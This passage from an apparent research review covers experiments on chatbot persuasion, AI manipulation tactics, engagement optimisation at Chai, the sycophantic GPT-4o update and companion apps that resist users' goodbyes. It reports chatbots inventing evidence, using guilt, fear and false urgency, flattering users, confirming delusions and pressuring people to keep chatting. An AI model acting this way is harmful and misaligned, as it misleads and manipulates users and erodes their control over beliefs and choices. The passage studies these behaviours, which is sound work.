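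Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second. Effects on other actions were smaller. In the first study, people donated about eight pence more of their bonus to the organisation. They could also raise money for it by clicking up to 100 times, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot made only 2.3 more clicks on average. That difference was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

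The researchers found little sign that the chatbot versions that changed opinions most also got the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, close to zero. Across the eight strategies in the second study, it was 0.18 and not significant. With so few versions, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation, but other results also suggest that opinions and actions respond to different things.

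In the second study, giving people information about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, though still by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signing by 21.2 points, and letting the chatbot combine all the strategies increased it by 23.7. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Someone who already cares about pigs may sign because a chatbot brings up the petition at the right moment, without changing their mind.

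This weakens the conclusions of the many experiments that measured only opinions. A chatbot that moves opinions twice as far as another may be no better at getting people to vote, donate or protest. A chatbot that hardly changes opinions could also have a large effect on actions, which a study of opinions would miss. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure behaviour directly. Signing a petition takes little effort, though, so their results may not extend to decisions such as whether to get vaccinated.

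Individual control also depends on whether people act on their own values. A person who finally signs a petition for a cause they have long supported has arguably done so, even if a chatbot prompted them. It is more worrying if the chatbot pressures someone into an action they would reject on reflection. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by counting signatures.

### When persuasion becomes manipulation

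Some of the chatbots in these experiments were clearly manipulative, because they invented evidence or arranged true facts to suggest a falsehood. A chatbot that gives voters accurate facts about a candidate's policies is mostly using rational persuasion, even though it takes a side. The petition chatbots are harder to classify. They concealed their aim, and some had instructions to make people imagine regretting not acting or to lead them through a series of small commitments. But much of what they did was ordinary campaigning.

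In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, researchers at Google DeepMind measured manipulative tactics separately from their effects. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. They told one version of the chatbot to use manipulative tactics, and gave another a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A third group of participants read cards with one-sided information. In the public policy studies, another AI model checked the chatbot's replies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency.

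| Public policy studies | Told to manipulate | Given only a goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a manipulative tactic | 30% | 9% | not applicable |
| Opponents who changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| People willing to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |

Both versions changed more minds than the cards did. The version told to manipulate used these tactics more than three times as often, but its results were not significantly better. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, perhaps because they put people off, or because the chatbot used them when someone was already resisting. A company would therefore have to examine its chatbot's conversations to judge how manipulative it is, because the number of minds it changes is not enough to tell.

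Manipulation may work better on other subjects. In the health studies, participants chose between two invented food supplements. Among those who initially preferred the one the chatbot wasn't promoting, 55% switched after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 41% for the version with only a goal. The manipulative version was also somewhat better at strengthening people's existing investment choices. Participants in India usually responded differently from those in Britain and the United States.

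Manipulative tactics are also hard to count. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched people's labels on only 57% of borderline ones. Experts agreed with it only slightly more than chance would predict. The difference between 30% and 9% is large enough to be informative, but a different judge could change either figure considerably.

### Paid attention

All of these experiments relied on people who had joined a study, usually for pay. In the large British experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. But they had set aside the time and had nothing else competing for their attention. Outside a study, people can close the window, look something up or hear the other side from a friend. The experiments therefore estimate how a conversation affects people who are already in it, not how many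 people a campaign could bring into one.

An assistant that people already use for advice does not face this problem. The DeepMind finance studies come closest to testing that situation, because participants believed they were trying out an investment service. Among those who had initially put most of their money into the other fund, 62% switched after talking to a chatbot with only a hidden goal, compared with 35% after reading the cards. But the money was hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own savings.

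## AI persuasion compared with human persuaders, advertising and other media

The danger from persuasive chatbots depends partly on how persuasive they are compared with people, advertisements and social media, and just as much on how many people each one reaches. A chatbot could be more persuasive than every human speaker in an experiment and still have little influence on an election if hardly anyone talked to it about politics.

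### Contests with expert persuaders

The largest direct comparison is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. The researchers ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a chatbot or a human who argued for a British policy proposal. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a chatbot or a human. The persuasive chatbots ran on leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and were instructed to supply information.

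| Human persuaders | Background | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | Chosen to represent the British population | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 selected online workers | Top performers among 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

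The debaters chose the issues, received three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research time, and could win £1,000. The chatbots still moved opinions by about 13 points, while the debaters moved them by 8. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had a larger estimated effect than the chatbots' average.

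Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Measured against the AI in the same experiment, their deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The lead of 4.6 points in the table is smaller than 6.0 because it uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

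### Speed and length

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test whether length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited one version of the AI to about 55 words a message and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

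The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. People thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less, while their enjoyment fell only about half as much. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from supplying more material, not from any special insight into the person it is talking to. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims were consistently more persuasive. But the researchers limited length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

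As in the earlier British experiments, whether the claims were true seemed to matter little, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation.

The format probably favoured the AI, because the humans could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and canvassers may be better in person than in a chat window. All the persuaders were strangers to the participants, so the results do not show that a chatbot would be more persuasive than a trusted friend or doctor. A tie with champion debaters is still some cause for concern, because a chatbot, unlike a debater, can hold many such conversations at once.

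### Donations, and what remains months later

The chatbots that changed opinions most in the petition experiments did not collect the most signatures, so a persuader that was better at changing opinions might not have been better at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in their fourth experiment, with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

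The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The researchers had told Claude to explain concretely what donations achieve, a strategy that had worked well in earlier research. Claude outperformed the canvassers in their own field, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than agreeing to a monthly payment.

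In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. For those who replied from the first three experiments, five to ten months had passed since their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another pound after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

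A single conversation therefore has only a small effect after several months. Even a short-lived effect could matter to a campaign that reaches people the week before a vote. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might hear the same argument many times, and these experiments don't show whether repetition would make the effect last.

### Why an earlier review found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, *Scientific Reports*, December 2025) seems to contradict these results. It pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuasion, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The AI's average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of about 25 points, even the top of that range is about 2.3 points, half of the AI's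 lead over the debaters.

The review covered older models than the contests with debaters did, and none was as capable. Its search ended in May 2025, and five of its 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already several years old by then.

Seven comparisons also tested a single written message. An AI can gain little from its speed when it and a human each write one short text, and the contests suggest that speed and length account for most of its advantage over human persuaders.

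The human side of the comparisons also differed. Nearly half of the participants came from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, which compared chatbots with polished videos that advocates or campaigns had already made, rather than with a stranger typing. In two other comparisons, people judged how effective a message seemed, which is often a poor guide to whether it changes anyone's mind.

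Hölbling and colleagues found that results varied much more between studies than chance would explain, and they tried to separate the causes statistically. With the model and subject held constant, AI did about half a standard deviation better in conversations than in single messages. But GPT-3 came out as more persuasive than GPT-4 in the same analysis. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that 12 comparisons are too few for this kind of analysis. The review is best read as a fair summary of what older models could do, mostly in short messages.

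### Newer models against campaign advertisements

Repeating an old experiment with newer models is a cleaner way to study their effect. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, a conversation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about as persuasive as a real campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran similar experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from later in 2025.

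This time the chatbots were more persuasive than the advertisements. An advertisement increased the share of people who thought undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state college fees by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots increased it by 20.3 points. Chatbots arguing against a higher minimum wage persuaded 13.6% of people, compared with about 5.9% for an advertisement. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the advertisement's video blank, so the researchers had to use an adjusted result from their earlier study.

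The newer models also wrote more, typically 614 words per conversation in the first experiment of the benchmark, compared with 281 in the earlier experiment with advertisements. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer replies rather than better arguments. The instructions also differed between the two experiments.

The benchmark's second experiment compared models available in November 2025, which companies have since replaced with stronger ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect (18.7 percentage points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). These averages have wide margins of error, but the order was the same on the minimum wage, where the estimates were more precise.

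An instruction to use facts and evidence increased Claude's persuasive effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In the large British experiments on political persuasion, a similar instruction had worked best on average. Chen and colleagues found that without the instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to take specific actions, such as calling a representative. People changed their minds more in conversations with such appeals, but this correlation doesn't show that the appeals persuaded them, since a chatbot may suggest a phone call because the person is already changing their mind. Still, a company that tests its model with one set of instructions could badly underestimate how persuasive it is with another.

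### Other media on a common scale

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement changed how favourably people viewed a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points out of 100. As a rough comparison, chatbots moved Americans' views of Harris and Trump by two to four points in 2024, which is more than the advertisements did but far less than the 13 points in the British contests. Much of the difference between headline figures comes from the subject, because most voters already have firm opinions about presidential candidates.

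*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on contact such as letters, calls and visits. Its best estimate of the effect on which candidate people choose in a general election was zero. Long, sympathetic conversations can be more persuasive on other subjects. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) found that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced transphobia for at least three months.

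Campaigns mostly use text messages to get supporters to vote, so the effects of these messages are hard to compare with changes of opinion. *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout* (Schein, Vafa and colleagues, 2021) estimated that a text from a friend raised turnout in the 2018 American midterm elections by about eight percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about one to 15 points. If the effect is anywhere near that large, the relationship between sender and reader probably explains much of it.

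Microtargeting, or tailoring messages to individuals using data about them, seems to make messages little more persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites 2024 work by Hackenburg and Margetts, which found that single AI-written messages tailored in this way were no more persuasive than generic ones. This fits the small effect of personalisation in the large British experiments.

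Social media companies influence people mainly by choosing what they see. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. After three months around the 2020 American election, these users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes had not measurably changed. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested a more specific change by showing X users more or fewer hostile partisan posts for ten days. This changed their feelings towards the opposing party by about two points out of 100.

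| Influence | What researchers measured | Change out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One AI conversation | Opinion on a British policy | 12.9 at once, 1.9 after five to ten months |
| One AI conversation | Opinion of Harris or Trump | 2.3 to 3.9 |
| One advertisement | Opinion of a presidential candidate in 2016 | About 1.2 |
| Ten days of a changed feed on X | Feelings towards the opposing party | About 2 |
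| Three months of a feed in order of time | Political attitudes | None detected |

Per person, a conversation with a chatbot is among the most persuasive things researchers have measured. However, the chatbot experiments paid participants to have a conversation and measured their opinions minutes later, while the Facebook and Instagram experiment followed people for months in their ordinary lives.

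### The exposure argument

Total influence is the number of people reached multiplied by the average effect on each, and most persuasion experiments measure only the average effect. An influence that works on one person in 20 but reaches a thousand people changes 50 minds, while one that works on one person in 2,000 but reaches 40 million changes 20,000.

Chen and colleagues estimated both for an American campaign. In their first experiment, a persuasive video and a chatbot each increased support for a policy by about five percentage points a month later. The researchers then worked out the cost of each persuaded voter:

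1. **Advertising.** Showing one unskippable YouTube advertisement costs about 5 cents at election prices. People pay less attention at home than in an experiment, so the researchers assumed that only 1% of the effect would survive, or 0.05 percentage points. Dividing $0.05 by 0.0005 gives $100 per persuaded voter.
2. **Chatbot.** The researchers spent $199.74 on Facebook-style advertisements inviting people to chat, and 55 did. With about 5 cents of computing for each conversation, this came to $3.68 per person. They assumed that the full five-point effect would survive, and $3.68 divided by 0.05 is about $74. Paying people to chat reduced the cost to $53, and recruiting them through a survey company reduced it to $48.

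The comparison depends heavily on the two assumptions about how much of the effect survives. The researchers had asked 12 experts about the advertisements, and the 1% figure was the lowest answer, while the median was 14%. Nobody had a comparable estimate for chatbots, so the researchers assumed that 100% of the effect survives, which they acknowledge may be too generous. The table applies other assumptions to the same costs.

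| Share of the effect that survives | Advertisement | Chatbot, paying to find users | Chatbot, users already there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots | $100 | $48 to $74 | $1 |
| 14% for both | $7 | about $340 to $530 | $7 |

Advertising is far cheaper than recruiting people to talk to a chatbot if both lose the same share of their effect. That would still be true if a newer model's effect were 50% larger. The estimate of $48 to $74 therefore does not show that chatbots are better value for a campaign.

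Recruiting people was also difficult. Of 8,253 people who saw an offer of a dollar to chat, only 73 sent at least two messages. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not yet pose a much greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods, but that this could change as more people used them.

### When people already talk to chatbots every day

When exposure is free, as in the last column of the table, the only cost is about 5 cents of computing, the same as the price of showing one advertisement. But a campaign can't simply buy this access to users. The company that runs the chatbot has it, as does anyone who can change the chatbot's instructions, pay for a place in its answers or take control of the system.

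The total effect could be large. Suppose that 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users ask about a political issue each week, and that the chatbot favors one side. If its effect is 0.7 percentage points (14% of five points), about 84,000 people would change their minds in a week. If they followed the pattern in the contests, most would return to their earlier views within months, but many would ask the chatbot again.

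Such an influence would also have little to counteract it. When rival parties both buy advertisements, the effects partly cancel out, but a user who gets political information mostly from one chatbot hears the side that chatbot favours. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, the companies supplying it could still favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Controlling this exposure is therefore a collective problem, because outsiders would need to be able to notice a slight bias in a private conversation and get the company to remove it.

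This power has limits. Users choose the subject, can switch to a competitor, and also hear from family and newspapers. A company caught steering its users would lose their trust. Hackenburg and colleagues also describe possible benefits, such as giving a small charity the kind of advocate that only rich organisations could afford before. If the chatbot's claims were accurate, people might be better informed as well as persuaded.

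### What real influence campaigns have achieved

In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The campaigns rated 4 and 5 on the company's six-point severity scale, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) reports that they were the first OpenAI had considered high-impact.

Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. They hired local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for and who wrote much of the published material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers and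 officials responded.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

These results fit the exposure argument well. ChatGPT made comments easy to write, but hardly anyone saw them. The articles did better because real publications already had readers. OpenAI said both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

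Nobody measured whether the articles or forgeries changed anyone's mind, so these cases provide little evidence of persuasive effects. They also include only operators whom OpenAI caught using its product, so someone running an open model on their own computers would not appear in its reports. As Antoniuk describes them, neither campaign relied on long conversations with voters, the format in which chatbots have been most persuasive in experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some political campaigns and covert operations have begun to hold such conversations by text.

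### Aversion to AI campaigners

A campaign may lose goodwill by openly using chatbots. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with wanted to discuss an issue they cared about. The researchers randomly varied whether they would talk to a person or a chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade.

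People found outreach by AI less acceptable, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid future campaigns. People felt a greater threat to their freedom to hold their own opinion when a person or chatbot openly aimed to persuade them.

People were no less willing to take part when the campaigner was a chatbot. In Britain, those who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively more favourably to a chatbot than others did, perhaps because arguing with a machine is less awkward. Participants only read a description of the outreach, so their answers may not predict how they would respond to a real message.

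Disapproval does not seem to make people much harder to persuade, either. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots that introduced themselves as AI were as persuasive as chatbots that pretended to be human, both immediately and five weeks later. Public dislike may therefore restrain those with a reputation to protect, but it would do little against an operator who conceals their identity by posing as seven invented journalists.

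## Product tests and conversation logs from deployed chatbots

Companies can compare chatbot versions on live users and analyse stored conversations to learn how a chatbot affects people outside paid studies. They keep most of this evidence private, but a few have published some of it. Outside researchers have also tested some products by posing as users.

### How Chai optimised for engagement

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe engagement optimisation at the companion-app company Chai. They argue that the most important thing to optimise in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is. Their method had four steps:

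1. They took GPT-J, a small open model, and trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland.
2. They collected 50 million records of partial conversations and labelled the chatbot's replies automatically. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages and did not press the button for a different reply.
3. They trained a second model to predict this label from the recent conversation.
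4. At each turn the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

The second model works like a preference model but learns from what users do instead of from ratings. The researchers tested several versions for 30 days on separate groups of new users and compared each with the same chatbot without a second model.

| What the second model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
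|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users were still active after a month without the second model, about 13% would still be active with the best version. Irvine and colleagues also report in their summary that conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in their detailed results is about 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different underlying chatbot.

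Of the three versions, the one that made conversations longest was the worst at bringing people back. Avoiding replies that users wanted to replace increased retention more, so some of the gain in retention may come from better replies. Chai's data can't distinguish this from a stronger hold on users, because the researchers did not measure whether the extra use made anyone's life better or worse.

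Their main measure of success, conversation length, also left out the heaviest use. On one day in October 2022, half of the app's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. A few very long conversations can make an average unstable, so the researchers counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This cutoff makes statistical sense, but it excluded the people most likely to have lost control of their use.

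GPT-J is tiny by current standards, and it is harder to find out what companies optimise for now. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that in live tests it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", but it did not specify which patterns or how much weight it gives them. A company may track return visits to detect faults, which can cause a sudden drop, rather than to maximise visits. To know whether it optimises for engagement, outsiders would need to see which measurements it uses to decide whether to release a new version.

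### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is roughly what the incentive argument predicts, but the combination made the problem harder to foresee, because a company can approve each change separately and still get an unwanted result.

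Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI released the update because the trial users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

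OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

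OpenAI could correct the problem quickly because ChatGPT runs on servers it controls and it still had the old version. Noticing the problem was harder because the live test measured whether people liked the chatbot, and people tend to like flattery, as Cheng and colleagues found in their experiments. OpenAI still noticed within three days of the release, probably because the change was large and sudden. It had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. If the same shift had been spread over those updates, it might never have stood out.

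Outsiders had little chance to prevent the mistake because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Most of what the public knows about the decision comes from the company's account. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a launch even when live tests look good, and to announce even subtle changes.

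### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Replacing GPT-4o was harder than undoing one update. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 was less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It did not remove the model from ChatGPT until February 2026.

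Users who campaigned for GPT-4o wanted a model that did worse than an updated GPT-5 on OpenAI's own tests of emotional reliance. In difficult conversations on this subject, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Some of the protesters may have been dependent on GPT-4o, while others may just have preferred its style, and both groups would look like loyal customers in usage data.

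A company in this position faces a conflict between individual and collective control. If it restores the model, it respects what its customers say they want, but it also shows that enough attachment can keep a risky product on the market. Timing probably mattered too, because people had only a few days to get used to the April update, while by August some had been talking to GPT-4o for more than a year.

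### When users say goodbye

One simple test of individual control is whether people can end a conversation when they mean to. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, and found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so an app often gets a clear signal that an absorbed user is about to leave.

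The researchers tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. They ran this test 200 times on each app, and two of the researchers classified the replies. They judged the reply manipulative in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, or 374 of the 1,000 replies from those five apps. They found no manipulative replies on Flourish, a well-being app.

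They then tested whether such replies keep people from leaving. 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye when told to. The researchers randomly assigned the companion's reply, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows how common each tactic was in the apps and how long people stayed after it in the experiment.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
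|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | not applicable | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Acts hurt or needy | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Refuses to let the user go | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

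Every tactic in the study kept people chatting longer than an ordinary goodbye. The most effective was the hint, in which the companion said it wanted to tell the user one more thing before the user left. The study's best-known result, a 14-fold increase in engagement, refers to the number of messages after this hint. The difference in chat time was 82 seconds.

Enjoyment did not seem to be the reason people stayed. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left expected enjoyment at about 57. It worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the first experiment's conversations in which people had kept writing. About three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. One person whose companion chatbot had role-played grabbing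 them by the arm suggested talking again after eight that evening.

Concern for its reputation might lead a company to avoid the other tactics, but it would not deter the company from using the most effective one, the hint. The researchers showed another 1,137 people a short exchange and asked whether they would stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after a needy one and 74 after a refusal to let the user go. After the hint it was 43, no higher than after the neutral reply, even though people recognised the hint as more manipulative. Recognising manipulation may still help users, because people who perceive an intention to manipulate them are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of the research.

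The audit's 37% depends on some debatable judgements. Friends also say "You're leaving already?", and on three of the apps the researchers chose popular characters at random, so a character that grabs the user's arm may be playing a part that many users enjoy. The result for Flourish suggests that companies can avoid these replies, though De Freitas owns shares in that app. Of the other five apps, Chai had the lowest rate, even though it had published its methods for increasing engagement. Its system may have changed since 2023, but optimising for return visits does not have to produce a clingy chatbot, perhaps because clinginess drives some people away.

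A delay of 82 seconds is a small loss of control. Some people may not have wanted to leave yet, since the researchers told them when to say goodbye. The experiments do not show what happens when an app delays people this way every night. People might learn to close it without saying goodbye, or they might stay longer each time.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Simulated users can show what a chatbot writes, but only real conversations show what people ask for and how they respond. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of disempowerment potential:

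- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In a severe case, the chatbot confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands over moral judgements to the chatbot. In a severe case, they do this systematically and trust only its ethical guidance.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions that depend on their own values, such as what to write to a partner. In a severe case, they do this in many parts of their life.

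To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers then read summaries of groups of similar conversations.

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two occurred in more than one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The average across all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who asks for advice about their marriage.

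When Claude distorted reality, it usually did so by agreeing too readily with what users already believed, and rarely by inventing facts. In one group of conversations, it treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user. Most users in such conversations asked for confirmation and built on it, and their claims tended to grow as the conversation went on. The pattern in these real conversations resembles the feedback loop that Chandra and colleagues simulated.

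Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of all conversations, users had adopted a false belief and appeared to act on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that did not reflect their values. Some had sent a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

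### From a percentage to 76,000 conversations a day

To show what their rate would mean at scale, Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and the same rate as Claude:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for reality distortion.

This illustrates scale and is not a count for any real product. It refers to conversations, so one person who has ten in a day counts ten times. Another chatbot could have a very different rate, depending on how it behaves and what people use it for.

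Small errors matter when severe cases are so rare. In tests, more than 95% of the AI model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this measure counts a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" as a success. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for 50,000 of the 76,000. The first filter caused errors in the other direction by removing about a tenth of the conversations with at least moderate potential or related warning signs. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

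### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they seemed to have made a judgement or taken an action against their own values. Users can penalise a harm only if they notice it, so a company that trains on these ratings would tend to reward the harms that users miss.

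These ratings do not prove that users preferred the risky replies. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more challenging chatbot. People looking for reassurance may also give higher ratings in general. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which assigned flattery at random, are stronger evidence on this point.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude generate 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select from increasingly large sets of those answers. The rate of disempowering replies did not change much as the sets grew. The preference model was therefore safer than raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it did not correct the problem.

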